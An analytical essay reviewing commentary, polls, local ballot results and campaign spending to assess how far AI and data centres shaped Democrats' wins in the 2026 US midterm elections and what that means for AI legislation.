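Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for Transformer, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, gave AI a larger role, calling it "a newly prominent issue" and noting that both parties had run on fears about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* went further and credited the Democrats' wins partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

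Both sides can find a poll to support them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election New York Times/Siena poll in which under 0.5% of people named AI or data centres as their most important issue. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A voter angry about her electricity bill could have named the cost of living in the first poll and still called data centres a major factor in the second. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests something similar, arguing that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

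The clearest results were local. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and credits a united opposition. Supporters of a broad coalition have reason to be encouraged, but Leicht could take the results as a warning, since a town can ban a data centre without making any AI system safer, and the company may build it elsewhere.

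Campaign money is harder to interpret. According to Gage, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. But if each already had a 90% chance of losing, all 11 would lose about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹) even if the targeting had no effect, and more often in a landslide, when candidates of the same party tend to lose together.

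The election result is therefore consistent with a strategy of talking about jobs, bills and children, but it didn't test that strategy against plain warnings of extinction or show whether voters had noticed who was paying for the adverts. At most, it is evidence against the idea that outreach had already turned the public against AI rules, because safety groups campaigned heavily and their side did well.

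The effect on officials may be larger. Hashim thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, so they agree more about the result's consequences than its causes. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) is an early sign of this effect. In it, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She had already put her name to an AI bill before the election, so the result may have helped her argue for regulation more than it persuaded her to support it.
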